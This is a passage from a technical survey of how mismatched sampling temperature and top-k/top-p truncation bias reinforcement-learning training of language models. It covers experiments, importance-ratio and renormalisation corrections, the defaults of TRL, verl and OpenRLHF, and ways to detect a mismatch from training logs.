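One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using a sampler whose weights had been slightly altered. When the sampler never received updates, training was stable only with rewards of 0 and 1. When the sampler received the learner's new weights after every step, training was least stable with rewards of 0 and 1 and most stable with group-centred rewards. This supports the argument that the harm comes from a sampler that changes with the learner.

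Another experiment tested three levels of noise added to the sampler's weights while training Qwen3-0.6B. Under the strongest noise, only methods that used score centering trained stably. Importance ratios capped at 2 worked at the lowest noise level, but training collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level and about 40 at the highest.

The results were similar for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. When the sampler used 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler also stored its attention cache at 4-bit precision, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and capped importance ratios reached 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, capped ratios reached 12%, and every other method stayed below 5%.

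Marek and Ryabinin ran score centering with four or five seeds in the two harsher 30B settings, but ran several of the methods it outperformed with only one. They also made the mismatches severe so that failures would appear in short runs. The results are good evidence that drift can destroy a run, but they do not show how quickly an ordinary temperature mismatch would do so.

When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with importance ratios. Centering removes the drift, but the remaining signal still reflects the sampler's distribution rather than the learner's, which matters more as the two models differ more.

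### The same bias under truncated sampling

Many samplers offer truncation in addition to temperature. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both make the sampler sharper than the policy, so the sign law predicts the same directions as for a temperature below one.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the two most likely are kept, the sampler draws them with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375 and never draws the third. If every token earns an advantage of 1 and the learner uses the original probabilities, the three logits change on average by +0.125, +0.075 and −0.2.

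The counterpart of dividing by T is support renormalisation. The learner rescales its own probabilities over the set S of tokens that the sampler kept:

log π_S(y) = log π(y) − log π(S)

where π(S) is the total probability of the kept tokens. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the same gradient as score centering. In the three-token example, the average update becomes zero. A run that both tempers and truncates needs both corrections, with the learner dividing its logits by T and then renormalising.

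In their main truncation experiments, Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature one, using top-k with k = 20 followed by top-p with p = 0.95. On the 2B model, entropy changed by −9.4 thousandths of a nat per step with masking and by +11.9 with failing. With a renormalised learner, the changes were +0.1 and −0.7. Token-level importance ratios left 98% of the gap, because truncation gives every kept token at a prefix the same ratio.

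With milder truncation (top-p sampling at 0.99), the gap between masking and failing was 28% as large as in the main setting. Making four clipped updates per batch instead of one increased the gap sevenfold.

The most direct test of net advantage also used truncated sampling. Starting from the failing rule, Wang and colleagues added a constant to all the advantages in each group, which left the ranking of its responses unchanged. As the net advantage rose from −0.16 to +0.07, the entropy slope fell almost in a straight line from +18.8 to −4.1. Because nothing else in the training rule changed, this is strong evidence that net advantage affects the entropy slope. Under exact sampling, such shifts had no measurable effect.

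### What happens over 100 steps

Wang and colleagues continued some of the 2B runs with truncated sampling to 100 steps. The model started at about 45% accuracy on held-out problems. The table gives later accuracy in per cent, averaged over two or three seeds. All rows except the second treat over-length responses as failures.

| Training rule | Final entropy (nats) | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
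|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing, uncorrected | 4.4 to 5.5 (step 50) | 28 | 0 | stopped |
| Masking, uncorrected | 0.07 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Length-weighted baseline | 4.5 to 6.5 | 56 | 23 | 22 |
| Gap-weighted baseline | 0.20 to 0.29 | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Renormalised learner | 0.21 to 0.26 | 56 | 62 | 69 |
| Exact sampling, length-weighted baseline | 0.22 to 0.26 | 58 | 66 | 70 |

Without a correction, training failed, with entropy rising above 0.5 nats by step 17. A length-weighted baseline delayed this until steps 34 to 35 but did not prevent it. The gap covariance was small at first, but as the policy flattens, it drifts away from a sharper sampler more quickly.

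The gap-weighted baseline takes this into account by giving more weight to responses where the sampler is much sharper than the policy. If δ̄_i is the average sharpness gap along response i, the baseline is

b = Σ_i L_i δ̄_i r_i / Σ_i L_i δ̄_i

The gap-weighted baseline cancels the combined first-order effect of the net advantage and the gap covariance on entropy within each group, without changing how the learner computes log-probabilities. Renormalisation is the more complete correction because it removes the drift at every prefix. The two renormalised runs ended at about the same accuracy.

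Masking avoided the explosion but drove entropy down to 0.07 nats. Its average accuracy reached 65% early and then stopped improving. At step 100, it differed from the corrected runs by about four points, a small difference compared with the variation between seeds, which ended at 61%, 65% and 69%.

Truncation also changed the outcome when Wang and colleagues divided the initial logits by 1.2, which raised the entropy. With exact sampling, entropy fell back to its original level. With truncated sampling and a length-weighted baseline, it passed 1.0 nats at steps 25 and 28, compared with steps 43 to 46 when the logits were not divided. High entropy alone therefore did not cause the explosion, since entropy kept growing only when the sampler was mismatched.

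The same pattern appeared in separate runs reported by Wang and colleagues, in which contributors to TRL, Hugging Face's training library, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. Final entropy was 3.63 nats with top-p truncation, 0.69 without it, and 0.54 with truncation when the learner's probabilities were also renormalised. Each setting had only one run.

### Accuracy and model differences

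The main accuracy test used a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, again with truncated sampling. Wang and colleagues started from a model trained for 20 steps without a correction and trained it for ten more, counting over-length responses as failures and penalising very long answers. They ran each continuation with four seeds.

The starting model scored 78.7% on 300 held-out problems. Uncorrected training lowered this to 75.3%, while training with the correction, a renormalised learner, raised it to 84.2%, about the same as the 84.0% from exact sampling. Average accuracy on four public mathematics benchmarks was 56.4% without the correction and 66.4% with it.

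The renormalised learner did better with every seed, but its 8.8-point advantage on the held-out problems has a wide 95% interval, from 2.6 to 15.1. Every run started from a model trained with the bias, so part of the gain may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 steps, and a run corrected from the beginning could show a smaller difference. The experiment also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost to a temperature mismatch, because the sampler ran at temperature one.

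The size of the entropy effect differs greatly between models. Under truncated sampling, the gap between masking and failing was −21.3 thousandths of a nat per step on the 2B Qwen model, but only −2.7 and −2.9 in two runs on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which is from a different model family. OLMo's entropy response was about an eighth as large even though the calculated drift was of similar size. The gap still had the predicted sign and again disappeared with exact sampling. OLMo's entropy moved by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats over 15 steps, which is small enough to miss in an ordinary training log.

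## When does sampling at a different temperature on purpose help?

The best experimental evidence for deliberately using different sampling and training temperatures comes from runs where the sampler uses old weights. There, slightly lowering the sampling temperature kept several runs from collapsing, provided that the training code reweighted the samples with importance ratios. When the sampler's weights are up to date, there is little evidence that using different temperatures works better than matching them.

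### Reweighting tempered samples

Suppose someone wants to sample at temperature T but still train the untempered policy π. Dividing the learner's logits by T would train π_T instead, and so, in effect, would score centering. Importance sampling keeps π as the target by multiplying each response's update by a ratio:

w(y) = π(y | x) / π_T(y | x)

Responses that the tempered sampler produces too often get a weight below 1, and those it produces too rarely get a weight above 1. On average the weights exactly undo the tempering:

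Σ_y π_T(y) w(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient. The method works only if the sampler can produce every response that the policy can. Any temperature above zero meets this condition, but top-k and top-p truncation do not, because weighting cannot correct for tokens that the sampler never draws.

The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Many programs instead multiply each token's gradient by that token's own ratio, and verl's *Rollout Correction* documentation describes both options. Exact token ratios remove drift at every prefix, but they don't correct for how often the sampler reaches a prefix or how well it continues from there.

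Suppose opening A ends the response with a reward of 0.85. Opening B leads to one more choice, which earns a reward of 1 if it is right, and the policy gets it right 80% of the time. The policy should therefore prefer A. But a sampler at T = 0.5 gets the choice right 94% of the time, so an update with token ratios favours B.

Han and Hu explain that updates weighted by token ratios follow the gradient of a surrogate objective, which measures improvement over the sampler. If the sampler is worse than the current learner, an update can improve on the sampler and still make the learner worse. Response ratios avoid this problem. Cao and colleagues prove that, with a fixed sampler and no KL penalty, response ratios are the only response-level weights, up to a constant factor, that can leave an optimal policy unchanged.

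### What the ratios cost

Sampling from π = (0.8, 0.2) at T = 0.5 produces the two tokens with probabilities 0.94 and 0.06. Their ratios are 0.85 and 3.4. The average ratio is 1, as it always is with exact ratios, and the variance is

Σ_v π(v)² / π_T(v) − 1 = 0.36

At T = 2, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.08. Variance compounds when the ratios are multiplied over a response. For n independent choices like this one, the variance of the response ratio is (1 + variance per token)ⁿ − 1. Over ten tokens, this variance is about 20 at T = 0.5 and 1.2 at T = 2.

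swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, gives a way to interpret these numbers. The effective sample size, 1 / E[(w / E[w])²], is the share of the samples that really contribute to the average. For the ten-token responses, it is about 5% at T = 0.5 and 46% at T = 2. Even a mild temperature of 0.8, with a variance of 0.02 per token, gives a response variance of about 15,000 over 500 such tokens. Exact response ratios are therefore impractical for long reasoning.

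With a real vocabulary, strong cooling increases the variance of the ratios more than the example suggests. At T = 0.5, the average squared ratio equals the vocabulary size times Σ_v π(v)², which is close to 100,000 for a confident model with a 100,000-token vocabulary. Nearly all of this comes from tokens so rare that a run may never draw them. The weights in most batches therefore vary little, but a rare token gets a very large weight when it is drawn. Heating avoids this problem because it gives rare tokens small weights.

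High variance in the ratios doesn't always make the gradient noisier. The table uses the same two-token policy, with a reward of 1 for one token and no baseline. Its last two columns show the variance of the update to the rewarded token's logit.

| Sampling temperature | Ratio variance, one token | Ratio variance, ten tokens | Update variance, unlikely token rewarded | Update variance, likely token rewarded |
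|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 20.6 | 0.41 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.013 |

Sampling at a different temperature can reduce the variance of the update, but whether a higher or lower temperature helps depends on the prompt. When the reward depends on an unlikely token, sampling at T = 2 halves the variance because the sampler draws that token more often. When the model already favours the right token, a lower temperature reduces the variance.

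### Capping the ratio

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed truncated importance sampling to deal with a different mismatch. They found that the inference and training engines can disagree sharply even with the same weights, to the point where one gives a token a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. Their remedy limits the ratio to a maximum C:

weight = min( π(v) / μ(v), C )

where μ is the sampler's distribution. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a workshop paper on the method, reports that it stabilises training even when the sampler uses much lower numerical precision.

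In the two-token example at T = 0.5, a cap of 2 reduces the larger ratio from 3.4 to 2 and the variance from 0.36 to 0.07. But the capped weights no longer fully correct for the tempering. If every token has an advantage of 1, the likelier token's logit should not change on average, and with exact weights it doesn't, but with the cap it rises by 0.07, nearly half the 0.14 it rises without weights.

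Discarding tokens with extreme ratios can be worse than applying no correction. If the code drops the unlikely token because its ratio exceeds 2, the more likely token's logit rises by 0.16, which is more than it would rise uncorrected.

Capping, clipping or masking token ratios also brings back Han and Hu's extra term, the covariance between a response's reward and the sum of its average scores. The average score at a prefix is now

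s̄_t = Σ_v μ_v f(w_v) ∇log π_v

where f(w) is the ratio after capping. With exact ratios, s̄ is zero at every prefix. With capped ones it differs from prefix to prefix, so subtracting one group mean cannot cancel it. A capped response ratio doesn't have this problem, because its average effect is the same for every response to the prompt. Han and Hu therefore recommend adding score centering to capped token ratios but not to capped response ratios. This removes the extra term, but the cap still gives too little weight to the tokens it affects.

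The bias from a fixed cap also falls mainly on tokens the model is unsure about. Yu and colleagues propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability for the token and λ is a constant, so the cap tightens as confidence rises. Their design relies on a measurement showing that the gap in log-odds between two engines barely depends on confidence. The gap caused by a temperature change does depend on confidence. With two tokens, dividing the logits by T changes the log-odds in proportion to their size, so there is no particular reason to prefer this cap for a tempered sampler.

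### Cooling within a response

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let it Calm*, introduce a deliberate gap to encourage exploration. Their sampler starts a response at a high temperature, where the choice of approach is still open, and cools as the response continues. For models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the temperature at token t is

T_t = max( 2.2 − exp(t/d), 0.1 )

with d starting at 25 and growing by 5 per training step. The first few tokens, which tend to be stock phrases, use a temperature of 1 instead.

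As written, this schedule lowers the temperature far more than it raises it. At the start of training, the temperature falls to 0.1 by token 19. After 100 training steps, it stays above 1 for about 96 tokens and falls to 0.1 near token 390. At 0.1, the sampler is almost greedy and capped ratios correct very little of the drift. In the two-token example at this temperature, a cap of 2 leaves 80% of the drift uncorrected.

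Correcting with importance ratios had mixed results. Without the ratios, the schedule beat fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on both small models when at least one of 16 answers had to be right. With truncated ratios, it beat them on the Llama model. On a stricter measure, the worst of the 16 answers, the ratios were needed to sustain the gains. The schedule also improved majority voting with models that had no further training, so part of its benefit probably comes from better samples and not from the gap between sampler and learner.

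### A cooled sampler with old weights

Generating responses takes much of the time in a training run, so large systems often let the sampler keep using old weights while the learner moves ahead, which makes the rollouts stale. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, tested whether a lower sampling temperature lets the sampler go longer without new weights.

Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO for 300 steps, mostly on GSM8K. The sampler received the learner's weights only every 96, 144, 192 or 288 steps, so the first batches all came from the initial model. Most runs capped token ratios at 2. Sampling temperatures ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, while the learner, the reference model and the KL penalty (β = 0.001) stayed at temperature 1.0.

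With new weights every 96 steps, three runs at T = 1 and three at T = 0.8 all ended at about 86% accuracy, though the runs at 0.8 reached 85% about 45 steps earlier on average. With new weights every 192 steps, the three 1.5B runs at T = 1 climbed to about 80%, then collapsed within a few steps of each other, just before the update was due, and ended between 47% and 61%. The three runs at T = 0.8 ended between 85% and 86%. A single run at T = 0.9 dipped at step 190 and recovered.

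The table shows the training step at which accuracy first fell at least 10 percentage points below its previous best.

| Model and task | Steps between sampler updates | Sampling at T = 1 | Sampling at T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 192 | 190 in all three runs | never, in three runs |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 288 | 190 | 250 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 144 | 120 and 130 | never in one run, 230 and 280 in two others |
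| 7B, GSM8K | 192 | 120 | 180 |
| 1.5B, MATH, doubled learning rate | 288 | 180 and 200 | 260 and 200 |

Pan chose the interval of 144 steps to test a prediction. The 7B runs with an interval of 192 steps had failed after 120 steps without cooling and after 180 with it, so a sampler update at step 144 should come too late for the uncooled runs and in time for the cooled ones. The results matched the prediction, but two of the three cooled runs then lost accuracy late in the second cycle, so a run that gets through one cycle can still fail in the next.

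On MATH, a harder set of problems, cooling helped less consistently. With one seed, the uncooled run fell to zero while the cooled run ended at 41%. With the other seed, both runs began to fail at step 200, and the cooled run ended at 39%, below the uncooled run's 59%. At the normal learning rate and an interval of 192, training did not collapse at either temperature.

Colder sampling was not better. With an interval of 288, the runs at 0.7 began to fail at steps 190 and 200, earlier than the run at 0.8. The run at 0.6 lasted longer but ended at 56%. In the MATH setting with the doubled learning rate, sampling at 0.6 failed earlier than sampling without cooling. Warming the sampler also hurt. An adaptive controller raised the temperature to 1.05 in the second cycle of a run with an interval of 192, and accuracy fell to 19%.

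Cooling also had a benefit that a smaller learning rate did not fully reproduce. Reducing the learning rate by a quarter or a half prevented collapse with an interval of 192, but average accuracy near the end was 82% and 79%, compared with 86% with cooling. All of these runs had 300 updates, and those with lower learning rates might have caught up if trained for longer. Training was also stable, with 84% accuracy, under a rule that drops failed responses containing tokens to which the learner now assigns almost no probability. Adding cooling to that rule brought no gain.

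Stale data needs correction with or without cooling, so cooling could not replace the importance ratios. Three runs at T = 0.8 without ratios, with new weights every 96 steps, collapsed to 3%, 29% and 35% accuracy, while the same setup with capped ratios was stable. Temperature mismatch was not the only possible cause, since a run at T = 1 without ratios also lost accuracy, even with new weights every 64 steps.

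### Why cooling helped despite the variance

Cooling looks like a poor choice based on the ratio variances alone. Pan's result differs from that example partly because the temperature was mild and the ratios applied to single tokens. At T = 0.8, the two-token policy has ratios of 0.94 and 1.33, well below the cap of 2. When the sampler has current weights, the cap affects only tokens with a probability below 1/16. The code also does not multiply the ratios across the response's tokens, so their variance cannot grow exponentially with length.

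The example also assumes that the sampler and learner share the same weights, so the variance at T = 1 is zero. Reinforcement learning usually makes a policy sharper, so cooling a stale sampler can bring it closer to the new policy. Suppose the sampler's weights still give (0.8, 0.2) while the learner has moved to (0.9, 0.1). The ratio variance is now 0.06 without cooling and 0.02 at T = 0.8. By the time the learner reaches (0.95, 0.05), the variances are 0.14 and 0.08. Cooling adds a little mismatch at the start of a cycle and removes a larger amount later.

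Pan's explanation is that a cooler sampler produces responses that are already likely under the learner, and the ratios on these change more slowly than on the improbable tokens that a hotter sampler adds. After 110 steps, the KL divergence between learner and sampler was 0.05 to 0.06 nats per token in the cooled 1.5B runs on GSM8K, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 without cooling. In the 7B runs, it was 0.20 to 0.27 with cooling and 1.3 to 1.9 without.

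The entropy figures support this account. In the first five steps of the 1.5B runs, before the learner could have changed much, its entropy at temperature one averaged about 0.3 nats on cooled rollouts and 0.7 to 1.0 on uncooled ones. The models were nearly identical, so the difference must come mainly from the prefixes the samplers reached. With cooling, the model trains on prefixes where it is confident. The KL divergence is still a poor predictor of collapse, since it passed one nat before some collapses, after others, and never in the run with the adaptive controller.

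Pan's finding appears to conflict with *Scaling Up RL*, in which a sampling temperature of 0.6 was unstable and 1.2 was safe. Pan suggests that the results differ because a current sampler has little mismatch to reduce, so cooling it only makes the rollouts less varied; heating a stale sampler adds tokens whose ratios soon become too extreme to correct. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that cooling left final accuracy unchanged at an interval of 96. But Pan did not test a sampler that received new weights at every step, and *Scaling Up RL* used a different model and task mix and probably applied the temperature in the learner.

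### When is a deliberate gap justified?

Pan's experiments give good evidence for cooling a stale sampler but weaker evidence for leaving the learner at temperature one. In a control run with an interval of 192, Pan used 0.8 for both the sampler and the learner. That run was also stable and ended at 84%, close to the 85% to 86% of the runs with a temperature gap. With an interval of 96, the run with matched temperatures reached 86%. These are single runs, but they suggest that most of the stability came from cooling the sampler, not from the gap.

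Sampling at a different temperature is justified when the untempered policy has to remain the target, for instance because users will sample from the model at temperature one or because the KL penalty should keep its usual meaning. If the sampler falls far behind the policy being trained, a temperature near 0.8 is then reasonable to test, along with different intervals between updates. The evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics datasets, and the experiments used a fixed interval, whereas delays in a real system vary.

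The ratios must use the probability with which the sampler drew each token. By default, vLLM, the inference engine in Pan's runs, records the probability before the temperature is applied. If the sampler has the learner's current weights, every ratio is then 1, and the temperature goes uncorrected whether or not the ratios are capped. Score centering would remove the drift that capping correct ratios brings back, although Pan did not test that combination. If the sampler cannot supply the tempered probabilities and the learner cannot reconstruct them, it is safer to use the same temperature for both.

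## How can the three settings be checked in code and training logs?

A configuration file gives the values of T, β and α, but it rarely shows whether the learner divides its logits by T. Two checks can settle this. One compares the learner's log-probabilities with the sampler's, and the other compares them with the learner's own entropy. Both are worth running before raising T, α or β to counter falling entropy.

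### Names and defaults

The table covers three open-source training libraries. The names and most of the defaults come from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page for TRL, verl's *Config Explanation* and OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*. OpenRLHF's default temperature comes from the code survey by Wang and colleagues.

| Setting | TRL (GRPO trainer) | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | `temperature`, 1.0 | `actor_rollout_ref.rollout.temperature`, 1.0 | `--rollout.temperature`, 1 |
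| β, penalty in the loss | `beta`, 0.0 | `actor_rollout_ref.actor.kl_loss_coef`, 0.001, but inactive unless `use_kl_loss` is true | `--algo.kl.init_coef` with `--algo.kl.use_loss` |
| β, penalty in the reward | no setting | `algorithm.kl_ctrl.kl_coef`, inactive unless `use_kl_in_reward` is true | `--algo.kl.init_coef` |
| α | no setting | `actor_rollout_ref.actor.entropy_coeff`, 0.0 | `--actor.entropy_coef` |

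For OpenRLHF's two coefficients, OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* uses β = 0.00001 and α = 0 in an example run on mathematics problems.

In verl, a configuration that lists a KL coefficient of 0.001 still trains with a β of zero unless one of the two KL switches is on. The default for the KL coefficient in the reward is unclear because the sample file lists 0.005 and the explanation below it lists 0.001, so it is safer to set it explicitly. The default entropy weight was 0.001 in an earlier edition of the verl page and became zero in version 0.3. An older script that leaves the weight unset therefore loses its small entropy bonus when run on version 0.3 or later.

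The same β can also give different penalties, depending on the KL estimator. The gradient of verl's default estimator, `low_var_kl`, on average follows the divergence with the two distributions swapped, as described earlier. Adding a plus sign to the estimator's name, as in `k3+`, keeps the logged value but replaces the gradient with an unbiased one.

Searching a configuration for "temperature" turns up unrelated settings. TRL's `sapo_temperature_pos` and `sapo_temperature_neg` control how gradually one loss function reduces the weight of tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot. OpenRLHF uses "DPO temperature" for the β of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of answers. Validation also has its own temperature. In verl it is 0 by default, so validation scores come from greedy decoding while training rewards come from sampling.

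TRL also has a `generation_kwargs` option whose entries override the main generation settings. A temperature set there would reach the sampler, but the learner might still use the main setting. The most reliable record is the sampling parameters that the engine received.

### Which trainers apply the temperature in the learner?

Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers in 18 frameworks, at a recorded version of each, without running any of it.

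| Does the learner divide its logits by T? | Trainers |
|---|---|
| Yes | verl, OpenRLHF, TRL's GRPO and AsyncGRPO trainers, Unsloth, NeMo-RL, open-instruct, slime, AReaL, prime-rl, SkyRL, rLLM (when it runs on verl), torchtitan (since October 2026) |
| No | ROLL, Megatron-LM RL, torchforge, OpenPipe ART, Atropos |
| Not determined | tinker-cookbook |

Of the five libraries that do not divide the logits by the temperature during training, only ROLL has a default sampling temperature other than 1. Megatron-LM RL and torchforge sample at T = 1 by default, so their sampling and training temperatures match unless a user changes the setting. ART and Atropos leave the temperature to the user or the training environment.

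ROLL's defaults are T = 0.95, top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, and truncation makes the sampler's distribution differ from the learner's far more than temperature does. For example, suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and every token has an advantage of 1. The temperature alone raises the more likely token's logit by 0.011 per draw on average. With top-p at 0.7, the sampler draws only the more likely token, so its logit rises by 0.20 per draw.

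In the survey, OpenRLHF and TRL's GRPO trainer have no correction for truncation, and verl has an optional one that is off by default. Truncation can be on even when the code doesn't set it. For example, Megatron-LM RL sends no top-k value to its inference server, which appears to use the model's own generation settings instead. For Qwen3, those settings keep only the 20 most likely tokens.

Several frameworks added corrections only during 2026. In October, TRL's AsyncGRPO trainer began renormalising the learner's probabilities over the tokens that the sampler kept, and torchtitan began rejecting any top-p below one until its trainer can do the same. These tables will date quickly, so the best way to check a particular version is to read the function that computes its log-probabilities. For example, a helper in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* passes the model's logits to a log-softmax without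 dividing them by the temperature, which is correct only for rollouts sampled at T = 1.

Wang and colleagues also classified 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes. They left 18 out of their counts because they had picked them from frameworks that truncate by default. Of the remaining 105, 55 disclose how they sampled:

| Training sampler | Recipes |
|---|---|
| No truncation, matched temperature | 46 |
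| Truncation, corrected | 2 |
| Truncation, not corrected | 5 |
| Temperature not applied in the learner | 2 |
| Not disclosed | 50 |

So 7 of the 55, or 13%, trained with an uncorrected mismatch. Depending on what the other 50 did, the share among all 105 could be from 7% to 54%. Most technical reports on large models don't disclose these settings, so the 13% describes public recipes, not the runs behind the best-known models. Developers often publish sampling settings such as top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 with an open model. Wang and colleagues treat these as evaluation settings, and copying them into a training run would create a mismatch.

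### Why a ratio of one proves little

The ratio in most training logs is computed from two sets of the learner's own log-probabilities. The code computes them for a batch once before the update and again during it, subtracts the first from the second, and takes the exponential. With one update per batch, both passes use the same weights and formula, so the ratio is 1 whatever temperature the sampler used.

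Suppose the sampler runs at T = 0.5 and draws a token to which the learner gives a probability of 0.8. Both learner passes give 0.8, so the ratio between them is 1. But the sampler drew the token with probability 0.94, so the ratio that matters, learner to sampler, is 0.8/0.94 ≈ 0.85.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* advises PPO users to check that this ratio stays near 1.0. This check helps catch updates that are too large, but it doesn't detect mismatched temperatures. The same is true of the clip fraction, the share of tokens at which the ratio hits its limit. Tests at T = 1 can't reveal the error either, because dividing the logits by one doesn't change them.

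### Comparing the engine with the learner

A better comparison uses the inference engine's log-probabilities, provided they describe the distribution the engine sampled from. By default, vLLM reports raw log-probabilities, which it computes from the logits before applying temperature and truncation. It can instead report processed log-probabilities, computed from the logits after these changes.

The exact meaning of "processed" has changed. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a prime-rl developer describes patching earlier versions to export log-probabilities after temperature scaling. From version 0.10.2, the processed values come after both temperature scaling and top-k or top-p truncation. The developer saw lower rewards after upgrading and suspected changes to the sampler, but doubted that the new export point was the cause. Moving it back to just after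 temperature scaling made no difference to the reward curve, and the problem was eventually traced to a fault in how the trainer loaded checkpoints.

The next table shows why the mode matters. It uses the policy (0.8, 0.2), a sampler at T = 0.5 without truncation, and identical weights in both programs. The last column is the engine's log-probability minus the learner's, averaged over sampled tokens.

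| Engine reports | Learner divides by T | Temperatures | Average difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | no | mismatched | 0 |
| Raw | yes | matched | −0.08 |
| Processed | no | mismatched | +0.08 |
| Processed | yes | matched | 0 |

Raw values hide a real mismatch in one case and cause a false alarm in the other. The negative sign helps identify the false alarm. With correct inputs, this average estimates a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so a value that stays below zero over many tokens means that the engine's reported values do not match the distribution it samples from. swift logs this estimate as `kl`, alongside `k3_kl`, a second estimate whose formula is never negative. In the false alarm above, `k3_kl` would be +0.04, which looks like an ordinary mismatch.

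A false alarm can also damage training if the code acts on it. By default, TRL discards responses whose ratio of learner to engine probability, multiplied over all tokens, exceeds 3. If the engine reported raw values and the learner divided its logits by T = 0.5, the ratio would typically pass 3 after about 14 tokens like these, and the trainer would discard most long responses.

A temperature mismatch can be detected from the variance of the importance weights, which swift and verl log as `chi2_token`. The variance is zero when the temperatures match and 0.36 in the mismatched case with processed values. The average weight can't be used for this check, because without truncation exact weights average 1 at any temperature.

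Requesting the log-probabilities of the same tokens after the same prefix at T = 1 and T = 0.5 shows which mode an engine is using. Raw values stay the same, while processed values change, from −0.22 to −0.06 for the likelier token in the example.

The temperature can then be found by comparing the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities in the sampler and the learner. For example, at T = 0.5 the sampler's processed log-probabilities differ by 2.77 nats, while those of a learner that doesn't divide its logits by T differ by 1.39. The ratio is 2, which is 1/T. If the learner does divide by T, the ratio is 1. Rounding differences between the two programs would not produce the same ratio for every pair of tokens, so this test distinguishes a wrong temperature from numerical noise.

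This comparison may be off in either library. In verl, the engine's log-probabilities are available only if `calculate_log_probs` is true, and it is false by default. In swift, `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics true` logs the differences without changing the loss.

It is best to compare the sampler and learner at the first step, before the sampler's weights can fall behind the learner's. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, anchors comparisons between low-precision setups at that step for a similar reason. Zhang's code also stops a run when the average difference exceeds 1.0 nat. This limit catches broken weights but is far too loose to detect a temperature mismatch, since even T = 0.5 produces a difference of only 0.08 nats in the example. A more informative test compares one batch at T = 1 with one at the intended temperature, both without truncation.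 With processed values and matched temperatures, the difference should remain small in both batches.

### A check that uses only the learner

If the rollouts were sampled from the learner's distribution, the learner's average negative log-probability for the sampled tokens should equal its average entropy over the same positions. This check doesn't use the engine's log-probabilities, so it works even if the engine reports them before temperature scaling.

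For the policy (0.8, 0.2) and a learner that does not divide by T:

| Sampling temperature | Average negative log-probability | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If the first column is lower than the second, the sampler's distribution is sharper than the learner's, and if it is higher, the sampler's is flatter. Over 100,000 such tokens, chance moves the average by only about 0.002 nats, so even T = 0.95 is detectable. If the learner also divides its logits by T, the columns agree at every temperature.

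The code has to compute both quantities from the same logits, over the full vocabulary, and before it masks any responses. Masking over-length responses first would remove an unrepresentative set of tokens and break the equality. Truncated sampling and stale weights can also make the check fail, so a failure shows that the sampler and learner differ but not why. The effects of a high temperature and truncated sampling could partly cancel each other.

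### Why entropy and KL curves are hard to compare

When the sampler and learner use the same temperature T, the logged entropy and KL usually depend on T as well as on the weights, as in the earlier two-token example. Suppose a trained policy has probabilities (0.95, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.20 nats. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 in both sampler and learner increases the logged entropy to 0.37 at that step, before any weight has changed.

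TRL's logged `entropy` is an average over the responses in the current batch, so it also depends on the sampling temperature, because a higher temperature produces prefixes after which the model is less certain. If TRL masks truncated responses, it leaves their tokens out of the average too, so two runs with different masking rules log different quantities under the same name. TRL's PPO trainer logs two entropies, `objective/entropy` on the rollouts and `policy/entropy_avg` during the updates, and their values can differ increasingly.

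Logs may contain several kinds of KL. One measures the policy's distance from the reference model, and another measures the gap between the sampler and the learner. TRL's `kl` is the first kind. TRL logs it only if the KL coefficient β is above zero, so a run without the penalty has no `kl` curve to compare.

The remedy is to score a fixed set of responses at temperature one throughout training, as Wang and colleagues did. Scoring the same responses with the reference model also gives a KL on fixed text. This KL can be compared across runs at different T, although it is no longer the divergence under the current policy. Wang and colleagues also recommend logging the net advantage and the sharpness gap, which together indicate whether drift is pushing entropy up or down.

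### Entropy is falling: a worked diagnosis

Suppose a run samples at T = 0.7, leaves over-length responses out of the loss, and has β = α = 0. Over ten steps, logged entropy drops from 0.30 to 0.17 nats. This looks like entropy collapse, and a natural response would be to raise one of the three settings.

When logged entropy falls, the first check is whether the policy has changed. If entropy measured at temperature one on a fixed set of responses is steady, the fall comes from the text the model now generates, and none of the three settings needs adjusting because of it.

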